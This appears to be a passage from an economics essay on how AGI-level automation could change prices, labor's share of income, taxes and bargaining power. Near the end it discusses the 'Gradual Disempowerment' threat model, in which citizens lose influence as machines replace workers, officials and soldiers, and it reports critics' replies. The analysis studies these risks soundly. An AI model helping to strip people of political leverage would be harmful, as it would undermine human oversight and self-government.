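Imas replies that singers are the wrong example, because education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of those people have their jobs at least partly because machines can't yet do the work, so we can't infer from that number how many customers would insist on a person. Starbucks provides better evidence. It tried using more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. But this is one company's experience with today's machines, and customers may feel differently about robots that can do things like remember their names.

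Trammell's argument seems stronger for entertainment and objects, where new products compete directly with old ones. It is weaker for services such as childcare, where parents may see any machine as a worse product. If Imas is right about those services, they will stay scarce however many machines we build, because the average person can't receive more hours of one-to-one human care than the average person provides.

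### What would become abundant?

RethinkX's claim that all products will get cheaper fits ordinary manufactured goods best. Making clothes, furniture, appliances and electronics takes mainly labor, machines, materials and energy, and an automated economy could supply much more of all four. Few people care who assembled their washing machine. Electronics might get cheaper later than the other goods because robots and data centers need some of the same components.

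Food also fits well. Most of each dollar spent on groceries pays for processing, transport and retail, which machines could take over. Farm owners receive only 7.1 cents of it, so farmland would have to become far more expensive to cancel the savings.

Services in which customers mainly want a result, such as tax returns, translation and taxi rides, could become cheap even sooner, especially those that need only software. Legal services contain more labor than almost anything else households buy, so wills and simple contracts could cost very little. But in a lawsuit the two sides compete, so if both can afford 100 times as much legal work, each may feel forced to buy it without either becoming more likely to win.

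Health care and education include some goods and services that machines could make plentiful and others that people may want from a person. A diagnosis, a generic drug or a math lesson could become nearly free, while an hour with a human nurse or teacher could become more expensive relative to almost everything else, as haircuts and live music already have relative to televisions. Poorer households would gain a lot if the machine version was good, even if only richer households could afford the human version.

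The claim is weakest for things that are valuable because there are few of them, such as original paintings, natural beaches and tickets to see a particular singer. Making everyone richer mostly raises what people are willing to bid for these things, since it doesn't create more of them.

Housing is the most important of the difficult cases because it takes about 16 cents of each dollar households spend. Its total labor share of 15 percent leaves out the people who build homes, so it understates how much automation could lower housing costs. In the earlier example, a $500,000 home cost $29,800 a year, of which $20,800 was for the building and $9,000 for the land. If machines cut the cost of the building by two thirds and the land rent didn't change, the home would cost about $15,900 a year, or 47 percent less. This drop would take time, because most people live in existing homes, and it would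 require cities to allow a lot of new building. If richer buyers also bid land rents up to two and a half times their old level, the home would cost about as much as it does now.

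## Who would capture the gains?

If the cost of labor fell by 90 percent and no other payment changed, someone who lives on wages could buy 81 percent less, and someone who lives on other income could buy 92 percent more. Workers could still be better off if the economy grew enough or if they had other income. Economists disagree about whether wages would rise or collapse after AGI, mostly because they disagree about how much land and other resources would limit growth.

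### What a smaller wage can buy

Suppose machines can do any job for a tenth of the current wage, so people have to accept a tenth of their old pay to compete. In the invented three-industry economy, where labor makes up 53.1 percent of the price of food, food that used to cost a dollar then costs 52.2 cents. A worker can buy only 0.10/0.522 = 0.19 times as much food as before, while someone whose income hasn't changed can buy 1/0.522 = 1.92 times as much.

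More generally, let s be the total labor share of what a worker buys, and let w be the new wage as a fraction of the old one. A dollar's worth of goods then costs sw + 1 − s, so

purchasing power of the wage = w / (sw + 1 − s)

If wages fall, workers' purchasing power also falls for any labor share below 100 percent, because the part of the price that pays for other things doesn't fall with wages. A worker who bought only legal services, where the labor share is 83.3 percent, would still lose 60 percent of her purchasing power.

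Many households have both wages and other income. A household breaks even if wages' share of its income equals labor's share of its spending, which is 53.1 percent here. A household that gets 80 percent of its income from wages can buy 46 percent less, while one that gets 20 percent from wages can buy 57 percent more.

These gains and losses cancel out because the economy makes the same amount of food as before. Workers had 53.1 percent of the purchasing power and now have 0.19 times what they had, while the others had 46.9 percent and now have 1.92 times what they had. Labor's share of income has dropped to 10.2 percent. At that share, output would have to grow to 5.2 times its old level before workers could buy as much as they used to. Without growth, they can make up the loss only with other income, such as dividends or government payments.

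Owners of machines can lose too. Cheap labor makes new machines cheaper, so the owner of an old one has to charge less for its use. The table adds this effect and shows the change in how much food each group can buy. It uses the same invented recipe for capital goods as before and the same yearly payment per dollar of capital.

| | Only wages fall | Machines also become cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | −81% | −69% |
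| Owners of existing machines | +92% | −9% |
| Landowners | +92% | +209% |

Landowners gain the most because nobody can make more land. But both columns unrealistically assume that output stays the same. If machines could do any job for a tenth of the wage, companies would build a lot more of them, and output would rise.

### Would wages rise or collapse?

The economist Pascual Restrepo studies what happens when output can grow. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, or compute, and that the amount of compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while design and hospitality may not be. Eventually, compute does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. In the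 simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute that would be needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers are still useful because the compute they save can be used for something else. Their wage is therefore the value of the compute it would take to replace them, and labor's share of income is H/(Q + H).

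Suppose Q starts equal to H, so labor's share is 50 percent. If Q grows to 100 times H, output grows about 50-fold and labor's share falls to 1 percent, but wages stay the same. Restrepo finds that keeping some jobs for people does little to change this result. If a hotel receptionist's wage rose above the cost of the compute that could replace her, the hotel would switch to compute.

Restrepo also argues that the average wage can't end up lower than it was before AGI. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, because in a competitive economy their departure would reduce output there only by the amount of their wages. But competitive markets already maximize total output, so the workers' wages must be at least as high as before.

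The average can hide large losses. If a shortage of compute slows automation, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but a lack of better algorithms slows automation, people can lose income suddenly. Accountants might earn more and more as AI takes over parts of their job, then take a large pay cut once AI can do the last part.

The argument about the zone also fails if people need anything else that is scarce, as Restrepo acknowledges. Workers who had lost 81 percent of their purchasing power would want to go back to trading with each other, but they would need farmland and would have to outbid companies that wanted it for data centers and solar panels.

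Epoch AI has published an argument that competition for land and other resources could push wages below subsistence, the level needed to stay alive. Suppose an acre can either grow food for two people or hold solar panels that power 50 robots, each doing one person's job. People can't charge more than it costs to hire a robot for the same job, so two people earn far less than 50 robots bring in. Unless building and repairing the robots takes nearly all the income they bring in, their owner can outbid the two people for the acre. Landowners would then switch from crops to solar panels until food became too expensive for people who live on wages.

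How far wages would fall depends on how much production relies on land. In the equation used earlier for preindustrial England,

output = A × Zᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

Z is land, α is land's share of income, and A is now productivity in general. If machines count as workers, L is the number of human workers and machines combined, and the wage is proportional to A × (Z/L)ᵅ. The table shows what happens if machines raise L 1,000-fold and the amount of land doesn't change.

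| Land's share of income (α) | Fall in wages if productivity doesn't change | Productivity growth that would prevent the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 1.4-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 2-fold |
| 50% | 97% | 32-fold |

Land receives about 5 percent of US income today. If that share stayed constant, as it does in the equation, fairly modest technological progress would be enough to protect wages. But land's share could rise a lot, as oil's did in the 1970s, if producers ran out of substitutes for land. An economy that doubled every year would grow 1,000-fold in a decade, so it could run out of substitutes quickly.

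Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage. He adds that even if it didn't, the total of wages and land rents would still rise. But a worker who owned no land could become poorer.

### How a saving divides along the supply chain

At Binder's estimate of 8 percent of the wage, replacing a bakery worker who earns $70,000 a year would cost $5,600 and save $64,400. Who gets the $64,400 depends mostly on who faces competition.

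| Market | Who gets most of the saving |
|---|---|
| Many AI suppliers and many bakeries | Shoppers |
| One AI supplier and many bakeries | The AI supplier |
| Many AI suppliers and one bakery | The bakery and its customers |
| Many of both, but few sites for bakeries | Landowners |

With competition everywhere, any bakery that kept the saving would lose customers to one that lowered its prices. If only one company sold the AI, it could charge almost $70,000 a year, slightly less than a worker costs. Bakeries would have no reason to refuse, and the price of bread would barely change. A second AI company would have a strong reason to undercut the first.

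When the bakery is the seller with few competitors, a simple textbook model gives a formula. If n identical firms each decide how much to produce, and demand falls steadily as the price rises, then

pass-through = n / (n + 1)

A monopolist passes on half of a saving, two competing firms pass on two thirds, and nine pass on 90 percent. Pass-through can be lower, as in Tadigotla's simulation of two AI providers. Because markups compound, sellers with market power at several stages can together keep more of a saving than any one of them could alone.

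Landowners can gain without doing anything. A popular street might have room for only ten restaurants, all of them always full. If each saved $100,000 a year on labor, new owners would compete to open there and would offer the landlord up to $100,000 more in annual rent. Menu prices wouldn't fall, because the restaurants couldn't serve more customers by charging less. In a suburb where anyone could build another restaurant, most of the saving would go to diners.

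The division may also change over time. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says that large companies have captured the early gains in almost every technological revolution. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that a few companies gained first from their investments in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wage gains followed. She adds that AI may not follow the same timetable.

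### Must capital's share keep rising?

Restrepo's prediction that labor's share will fall to zero depends on compute growing forever. Trammell and Patel make a similar prediction in an essay about Thomas Piketty, the economist who argued that capital's share of income tends to rise as wealth accumulates. They think he was wrong about the past but that AI will make his claim true. Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share could rise a lot without reaching 100 percent.

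The effect of extra machines on capital's share depends on how easily they can replace workers. Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and the number of machines per worker doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, the return on each machine falls so much that capital's share drops to 25 percent. If the elasticity is 2, the share rises to 49 percent. Most estimates for the past are well below 1, which is why many economists rejected Piketty's argument. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the elasticity above 1.

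Even then, investors stop adding machines once the return gets too low. Albrecht suggests they might want 3 percent a year for waiting, plus 30 percent to cover the falling value of AI hardware, which falls mostly because better models replace old ones. Capital could grow without limit only if each dollar of it earned more than 33 cents a year forever. If the return ever fell below that, capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

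That return seems easier to achieve given Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output every year. Obsolescence is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because an old chip loses value when a new one does more for the same money. The economy's total computing power can therefore keep growing even if the total value of its chips doesn't.

Albrecht also mentions land, which is a more serious obstacle. But if a shortage of land stopped capital from growing, much of the income might go to landowners instead of workers, and Albrecht's basic model leaves landowners out. Labor's share has a better chance of staying well above zero if people keep paying for human care, teaching and other work they want a person to do.

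Restrepo's model is a counterexample to Albrecht's further claim that labor would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In the model, compute can perfectly replace workers in all automated work, but compute is scarce, so people still earn what the compute needed to replace them would cost.

### Labor's share of US income in 2026

Labor's share of US nonfarm business output was already at a record low of 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), whose data begin in 1947. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960.

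The other measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. This measure also covers housing, and it doesn't count any self-employed earnings as pay. Neither measure is directly comparable to the 54 percent total labor share of consumer spending, which includes foreign workers and is an average for 1997–2023.

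Pay can rise even as labor's share falls. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4 percent and hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent after inflation. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by econjared, quotes the journalist Greg Ip's figures that hourly wages have risen 3 percent since the end of 2019, adjusted for inflation, and profits 50 percent.

*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, puts the labor share at around 63 percent through the late twentieth century. The share fell in the 2000s, stabilized in the 2010s, and has since dropped to 1.6 percentage points below its level before the pandemic. Essentially all of the decline in payrolls' share between 2019 and 2024 happened within industries, not because spending shifted to industries that use less labor. The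 researchers see little evidence that the recent decline differs from earlier ones.

It is harder to say why industries pay out less of their income to workers. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that technology played some role in the decline after the pandemic. It finds less evidence for market power on its own, though new technology may have given firms more of it. Herrendorf and Bridgman attributed an earlier decline, which ended in 2016, mainly to markups. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* lists other proposed causes, including competition from China and workers' weaker bargaining power.

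Daco attributes the recent productivity gains to a decade of older automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and investment in equipment, so AI is probably not the main cause so far. But he thinks labor's share could fall below 50 percent.

The think tank ITIF argues in *the false panic over workers declining share of income* (2026) that the concern is exaggerated. It says companies kept most of their additional profits to reinvest. Between early 2015 and early 2026, net dividends and interest payments by private companies rose by 52 percent, while the income of households and government rose by 72 percent. But reinvested profits belong to shareholders, who can benefit through higher share prices. The investment may eventually raise wages too, but that depends on whether the new equipment helps workers or replaces them.

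### Gains across countries

Countries can gain from AI even if they don't use much of it, because they can import things that AI has made cheaper elsewhere. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these gains for OECD and G20 members, using a model that links countries and industries through trade. In its central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, and raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. Over a decade, that adds 1 to 10 percent to real income per person.

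To gain the most from AI, a country has to use it as well as buy cheaper imports. Consider a country that sells accounting services abroad and buys phones with the money. If AI halves the world price of accounting, the country has to do twice as much accounting for each phone. Its firms can manage that if they use AI too, but otherwise they lose customers or have to cut pay. Filippucci and colleagues therefore find that countries that depend on other countries' AI gain only moderately, though they may also learn to use it from their trading partners. The projected gains are larger in richer countries, so AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries even if nearly all of them benefit.

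These estimates are for AI much more limited than AGI. With AGI, a country that mainly exports cheap labor would be like a worker who owns nothing but their labor. The price of its exports would fall faster than the price of its imports, because import prices also cover capital and land. A country with large mineral deposits would be more like the landowner.

Countries that make AI hardware are already gaining. US net imports of large computers, a category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual pace of $450 billion in 2026, according to figures in Roytburg's article. Part of that money returns to the United States because American companies design many of the chips.

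### Taxes and redistribution

Automation can reduce tax revenue if governments tax work more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of all other income. If wages fall from 60 to 10 percent of total income, tax revenue falls from 24 to 16.5 percent. The economy would then have to grow by 45 percent for the government to collect as much as before. More people might also need support.

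Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with higher rates for richer people, and call it "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht objects that such a tax could hurt the people it is supposed to help. If savers insist on earning 4 percent a year after tax, a 20 percent tax means capital must earn 5 percent before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, so workers produce less and wages fall. If every country had the same tax, owners couldn't avoid it by moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

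This objection is strongest while people and machines work together. In Restrepo's long-run economy, wages no longer depend on how much compute there is, so taxing compute would slow growth without lowering wages. The best tax may therefore change as automation advances.

Albrecht credits the economist Basil Halperin with pointing out that governments could also tax consumption or land. A consumption tax doesn't discourage saving in the same way, but it might raise little money at first if the economy reinvested most of its output. Land can't move or disappear when it is taxed, and landowners may be among the biggest winners.

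Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. But unlike land, compute has to be built, and companies would build fewer data centers if the government took most of the income from privately owned ones. The government could avoid this problem by paying for data centers itself or by buying shares in the companies that build them.

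The amount of redistribution needed would depend mainly on growth. In the example at the start, where output stayed the same, restoring workers' purchasing power would take 43 percent of everything the economy produced, or almost half of everyone else's income. If output had grown tenfold, the government could give workers as much as they had before with 5.3 percent of output, even if they earned nothing.

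## What would happen to people's bargaining power?

Workers can have a lot of bargaining power even if their pay is a tiny part of a product's price, as long as nobody else can do their job. They lose that power once a machine can do it. Some researchers expect citizens to lose their influence over governments in a similar way, because governments would no longer need them as taxpayers or soldiers. Critics reply that votes, property and laws can protect people whose work nobody needs.

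### Why a small share can go with great leverage

Labor's share of cost, the output an economy would lose if workers stopped working, and people's political influence are separate things. Two hypothetical firms, each with yearly sales of $10 million, illustrate why labor's share of cost is a poor measure of the damage workers could do by leaving.

An automated bakery employs two technicians, who earn $100,000 each and are the only people who can keep its ovens running. If they left, the bakery would lose all its sales but save their pay and the $6 million it spends on flour, electricity and other supplies. A translation agency pays 100 translators $80,000 each. It could switch tomorrow to software that does the same work for $8.4 million a year.

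| | Bakery | Translation agency |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | $0.2 million | $8 million |
| Labor's share of sales | 2% | 80% |
| Yearly loss to the firm if they left | $3.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Loss compared with their pay | 19 times | 0.05 times |

The technicians could hold out for up to 20 times their current pay before the owners would do better to close the bakery. The translators can't get a raise of more than 5 percent.

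Neither group necessarily has political influence. The technicians can stop the ovens but can't change a law, and retired people can help vote a government out even though they do no paid work.

Labor's share isn't a reliable measure of demand for workers either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Labor's share can therefore fall while wages rise, and a policy that raises the share can lower wages.

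### When can workers win a raise?

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), asked when a strike by one group of workers, such as the plasterers on a building site, could greatly raise their pay. The table shows his four conditions and how cheap machine labor might affect each.

| Workers can win more if | Marshall's example | Likely effect of cheap machine labor |
|---|---|---|
| Employers have no good substitute for them | Nobody else can plaster well at a moderate price | Machines become a substitute |
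| Customers have no good substitute for the product | Buyers pay more for a house rather than go without | Automated competitors offer similar products |
| Their pay is a small part of the cost | A 50 percent raise hardly changes the price of a house | Human pay becomes a smaller part of most costs |
| Other suppliers accept less when production falls | Bricklayers with no other work take lower pay, leaving more money for plasterers | Owners of general-purpose robots can use them elsewhere |

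So only the condition about cost shares clearly becomes easier to meet. Marshall also thought employers would limit the plasterers' power by hiring outsiders or using less plaster.

In 1932 the economist John Hicks turned these conditions into a formula, and economists now call them the Hicks-Marshall rules. Textbook versions such as UC Davis' *Hicks Marshall Laws of Derived Demand* describe when a raise will cost many jobs. If employers can buy as much as they want of every other input at a fixed price,

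percentage of jobs lost per 1 percent raise = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here, s is the workers' share of costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution between workers and other inputs, and η is the percentage by which sales fall when the product's price rises by 1 percent. The first term covers workers whom employers replace, and the second covers jobs lost because customers buy less. The table shows the results when η is 1.

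| | Workers are 5% of costs | Workers are 50% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace (σ = 0.2) | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Easy to replace (σ = 2) | 1.95 | 1.50 |

Economists call the advantage of being a small cost "the importance of being unimportant". This advantage exists only in the top row. *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) explains Hicks's finding that a small share helps workers if customers can turn away from the product more easily than employers can replace the workers, and hurts them otherwise. A small share protects workers from customers' reactions to higher prices but not from replacement. A bakery's only accountant may be in a strong position, but her small share of the costs stops helping her once software can do the accounts.

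The advantage also shrinks as workers use it, because raises increase their share of costs. In *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, Chirinko and Mallick (2006) found that Hicks had mistakenly treated this share as constant. Suppose plastering is 5 percent of the cost of a house and builders can't use less of it. If plasterers' pay rises 20-fold, the house costs almost twice as much and plastering is 51 percent of the cost. Plasterers' jobs then depend heavily on how customers react to the higher price. Chirinko and Mallick show that once the share can change, there are exceptions even to the rule that a raise eliminates more jobs when workers are easier to replace.

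### Can input-output tables measure leverage?

The sociologist Luca Perrone used input-output tables to estimate workers' "disruptive potential" in a paper published posthumously in 1984. *Power Dynamics in Global Production Networks* (Iliopoulos, Galanis and colleagues, 2019) reports that he counted each industry's links to the industries that buy from it. Other sociologists later added links to its suppliers, since a strike at a carmaker also hurts steel mills.

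The tables record purchases and pay, but not how easily a buyer could manage without a particular input. Suppose a group of workers receives 2 percent of a product's price, everyone in the group leaves, and the amounts of all other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1,

remaining output = (1 − 0.02)^(σ/(σ−1))

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output lost |
|---|---|
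| Perfect substitutes | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 1.1 | 20% |
| 1 or less | 100% |

The same entry in the table could mean almost no damage or a complete shutdown. The tables also leave out how many people could learn the job, how long stocks would last, and whether the workers have a union.

Iliopoulos and colleagues found that industries that traded more with other industries worldwide had much higher profits, with correlations of around 0.9. But they divided each industry's profits by total value added, so large industries scored high on both measures. When they counted trading partners instead of the value of trade, the correlation in one 1995 data set was about zero. Profits also go to owners, so this is weak evidence about workers' bargaining power.

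In *Input specificity and labor's bargaining power*, Samartzidis, Mundt and Schulz (2024) looked for signs of how replaceable an industry's products are. They hypothesized that workers who make specialized inputs receive a larger share of the income they produce. Such work may require rare skills, and a strike would do more damage because customers couldn't easily buy the input elsewhere. Workers may benefit from the threat of a strike without going on one.

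The study covers 14 industries in each of 248 European regions from 2000 to 2010. For each industry in a region, the researchers drew a tree of its customers, the customers' customers, and so on, leaving out links that carried less than 1.5 percent of a seller's output. If the industry sells directly to every other industry in the tree, the tree looks like a star, which suggests a general-purpose product such as a raw material. If each industry sells to only one other, the tree looks like a chain, which suggests a product made for a particular use.

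To score the shape of a tree, they counted the industries in the branch starting at each industry, including itself, and added up the counts. A star of 10 industries gives a total of 19, and a chain of 10 gives 55. With 100 industries, the totals are 199 and 5,050. In a star, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of industries, which gives a score of 1, while in a chain it grows roughly with the square of that number, which gives a score of 2. The regions' scores ranged from 1.30 to 1.61.

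Regions that sold more specialized inputs did have higher labor shares. On average, a region that scored one standard deviation (0.04) higher on specialization had a labor share about 3 percentage points higher. But much of this gap reflects differences between countries. When Samartzidis and colleagues accounted for those, the gap fell to 0.8 points, and it stayed at 0.7 to 0.9 points when they also controlled for things like unemployment and the size of the region's economy.

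Samartzidis and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, not proof of cause and effect. They also can't separate the value of rare skills from the threat of strikes. In Eastern Europe, the scores were similar to those in the West but had no clear link to labor shares. They suspect that workers there couldn't use their position because unions usually bargain with one employer at a time.

There is less evidence from actual strikes. Samartzidis and colleagues cite Jörg Nowak's study of Brazilian truck drivers, who went on strike in 2018. Logistics workers control bottlenecks in supply chains, but Nowak found that they struggle to use this control to win higher wages, partly because of their unions' politics. Samartzidis and colleagues suggest that these workers may also be too easy to replace. In their own data, the link between specialized inputs and labor shares was no stronger in regions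 with a lot of logistics work.

Shortages can also raise pay without any strike, as with the electricians who build data centers.

### The last human step

Automation can increase the remaining workers' bargaining power until machines can do their tasks too. Suppose making a bicycle takes 20 tasks, each done by a different worker for $10, and the bicycle sells for $200. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks for 80 cents each, or $15.20 in total. If buyers would still pay $200, the workers who do the last task could hold out for as much as $184.80 per bicycle. Once a machine can do that task for 80 cents too, they can't charge more than that.

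This is why it can matter so much whether a supply chain needs almost no human labor or none at all. Labor's share of the price might barely change when the last human task is automated, but the owners could then ignore a strike. Restrepo's accountants, who earn more and more until AI can do the last part of their job, would lose their bargaining power in the same way.

Binder's argument that freed workers can do the remaining tasks weakens the case for a large raise. For every worker on the last bicycle task, 19 others have just lost their jobs. If those 19 can learn the task in a day, they will compete for it, and pay will fall toward what they will accept. If the task requires ten years of training or a license that few people can get, the workers who already do it could keep their bargaining power much longer.

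Competition weakens each worker's position, but employers still need workers collectively. If production grew 20-fold, everyone who had lost a job could be doing the last task machines couldn't do, and employers would run short of workers again. That would take a little over four years if production doubled every year. Workers might lose leverage, regain it during the boom, and lose it again once machines could do that task too.

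According to *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about incentives after AGI, people might still earn money from manual labor while AI can work only on computers, but better robots would end this.

Workers' bargaining power also depends on how quickly a strike would disrupt production. If power plants still needed human operators, a strike could stop factories the same day. If people were needed only to build the machines, and a tenth of the remaining machines wore out each year, half would still be running more than six years after the builders stopped work. Employers could use that time to automate the builders' jobs.

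### Why governments might stop needing citizens

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies, and carry out decisions. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on how these needs helped democracy spread. Most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around major wars, when leaders needed large armies and more taxes and offered political rights in return. Industrialization also made educated workers more valuable, which gave rulers and employers a reason to support public education.

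But an individual factory owner gained little from educating a whole country, and the benefits took decades to arrive. Von Knebel also finds little support for the idea that rulers gave up power mainly because they feared armed citizens. Countries with more guns per person are not noticeably more democratic.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over governments without a sudden takeover by AI. Countries that replaced officials and soldiers with machines would gain an advantage over countries that didn't, so every country would have a reason to replace more of them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to write and interpret laws that few citizens could understand. Strikes would lose their force because employers could use machines instead.

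Soldiers and police matter most in this argument because they can refuse orders. Rulers also have to avoid angering the communities their soldiers come from. A government could automate its offices and tax collection and still depend on soldiers and police. If machines could do the soldiers' work, and also detect and stop protests early, citizens would lose the threat of revolt as well as the threat of a strike.

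Binder adds that a country with few people could become a great military power. If its automated economy doubled every year, a two-year head start would give it four times the production of an otherwise similar rival.

*The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil. A government that depends on income taxes benefits from schools, courts and roads because they help its citizens earn more. A government that lives on oil revenue needs only enough workers and infrastructure to extract and export oil. It proposes tracking where governments get their revenue. Company taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies as much as these two countries rely on oil, they would have less reason to invest in people.

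### Could people keep power without being needed?

AI may not bring governments money as easily as oil does. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a country that taxes work more heavily than capital. Automation raises the economy's value added by 12 percent, but the government's deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of value added, mostly because more income goes to capital owners, who are taxed less. The model assumes everyone keeps a job, so the real problem could be worse. Such a government would still need taxpayers, but the most important ones might be the owners of AI, who could then demand more influence.

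Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each had its own autocrat who ruled for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

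Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in places like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Their explanation is not very reassuring about welfare under AGI, since surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

Norway is a better example of people keeping influence over a government that has another source of income. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* reports that the law made oil and gas reserves common property before production began. Norway's oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies avoided this. Existing institutions may therefore protect people better than Binder's comparison to petrostates suggests.

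Von Knebel describes another explanation for why oil states are often undemocratic. The political scientist Carles Boix argues that wealthy people fear democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad, because this limits how heavily voters can tax them. Owners of oil wells can't move them, so they have more to lose from democracy. If Boix is right, AI's effect on democracy may depend partly on how easily its owners can move it abroad. They can move software in seconds, but not data centers or power plants.

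Ownership could also replace wages as a source of influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, critical notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent and give the proceeds to people. The notes accept that a small group could end up with most of the wealth and power, but argue there is little reason to expect that group to lose control too, as long as AI does what its owners want.

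David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, doubts that ownership is enough. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he compares people today to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new industrial wealth went to others. This fits the evidence that English land rents stayed nearly flat while industry grew. A household that owned shares in a wide range of companies, including new ones, would be better protected than one that owned only its home.

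People might also keep some leverage by selling services that customers want a person to provide. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that even if parents want human teachers, governments would have no economic reason to fund schools. But private demand could remain, and if wealthy people insisted on human nurses, the nurses could still bargain over their pay. Only people with money could hire them, so this leverage would depend on who owns the machines, and a strike by nurses would not stop an automated army.

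People can vote whether or not they work, and a majority could vote to tax AI companies or buy shares for everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will be able to respond to problems as they appear, with help from honest AI advisers. But waiting is risky if governments listen to people partly because they work, since citizens can strike for a share of the machines only while someone still needs their labor.
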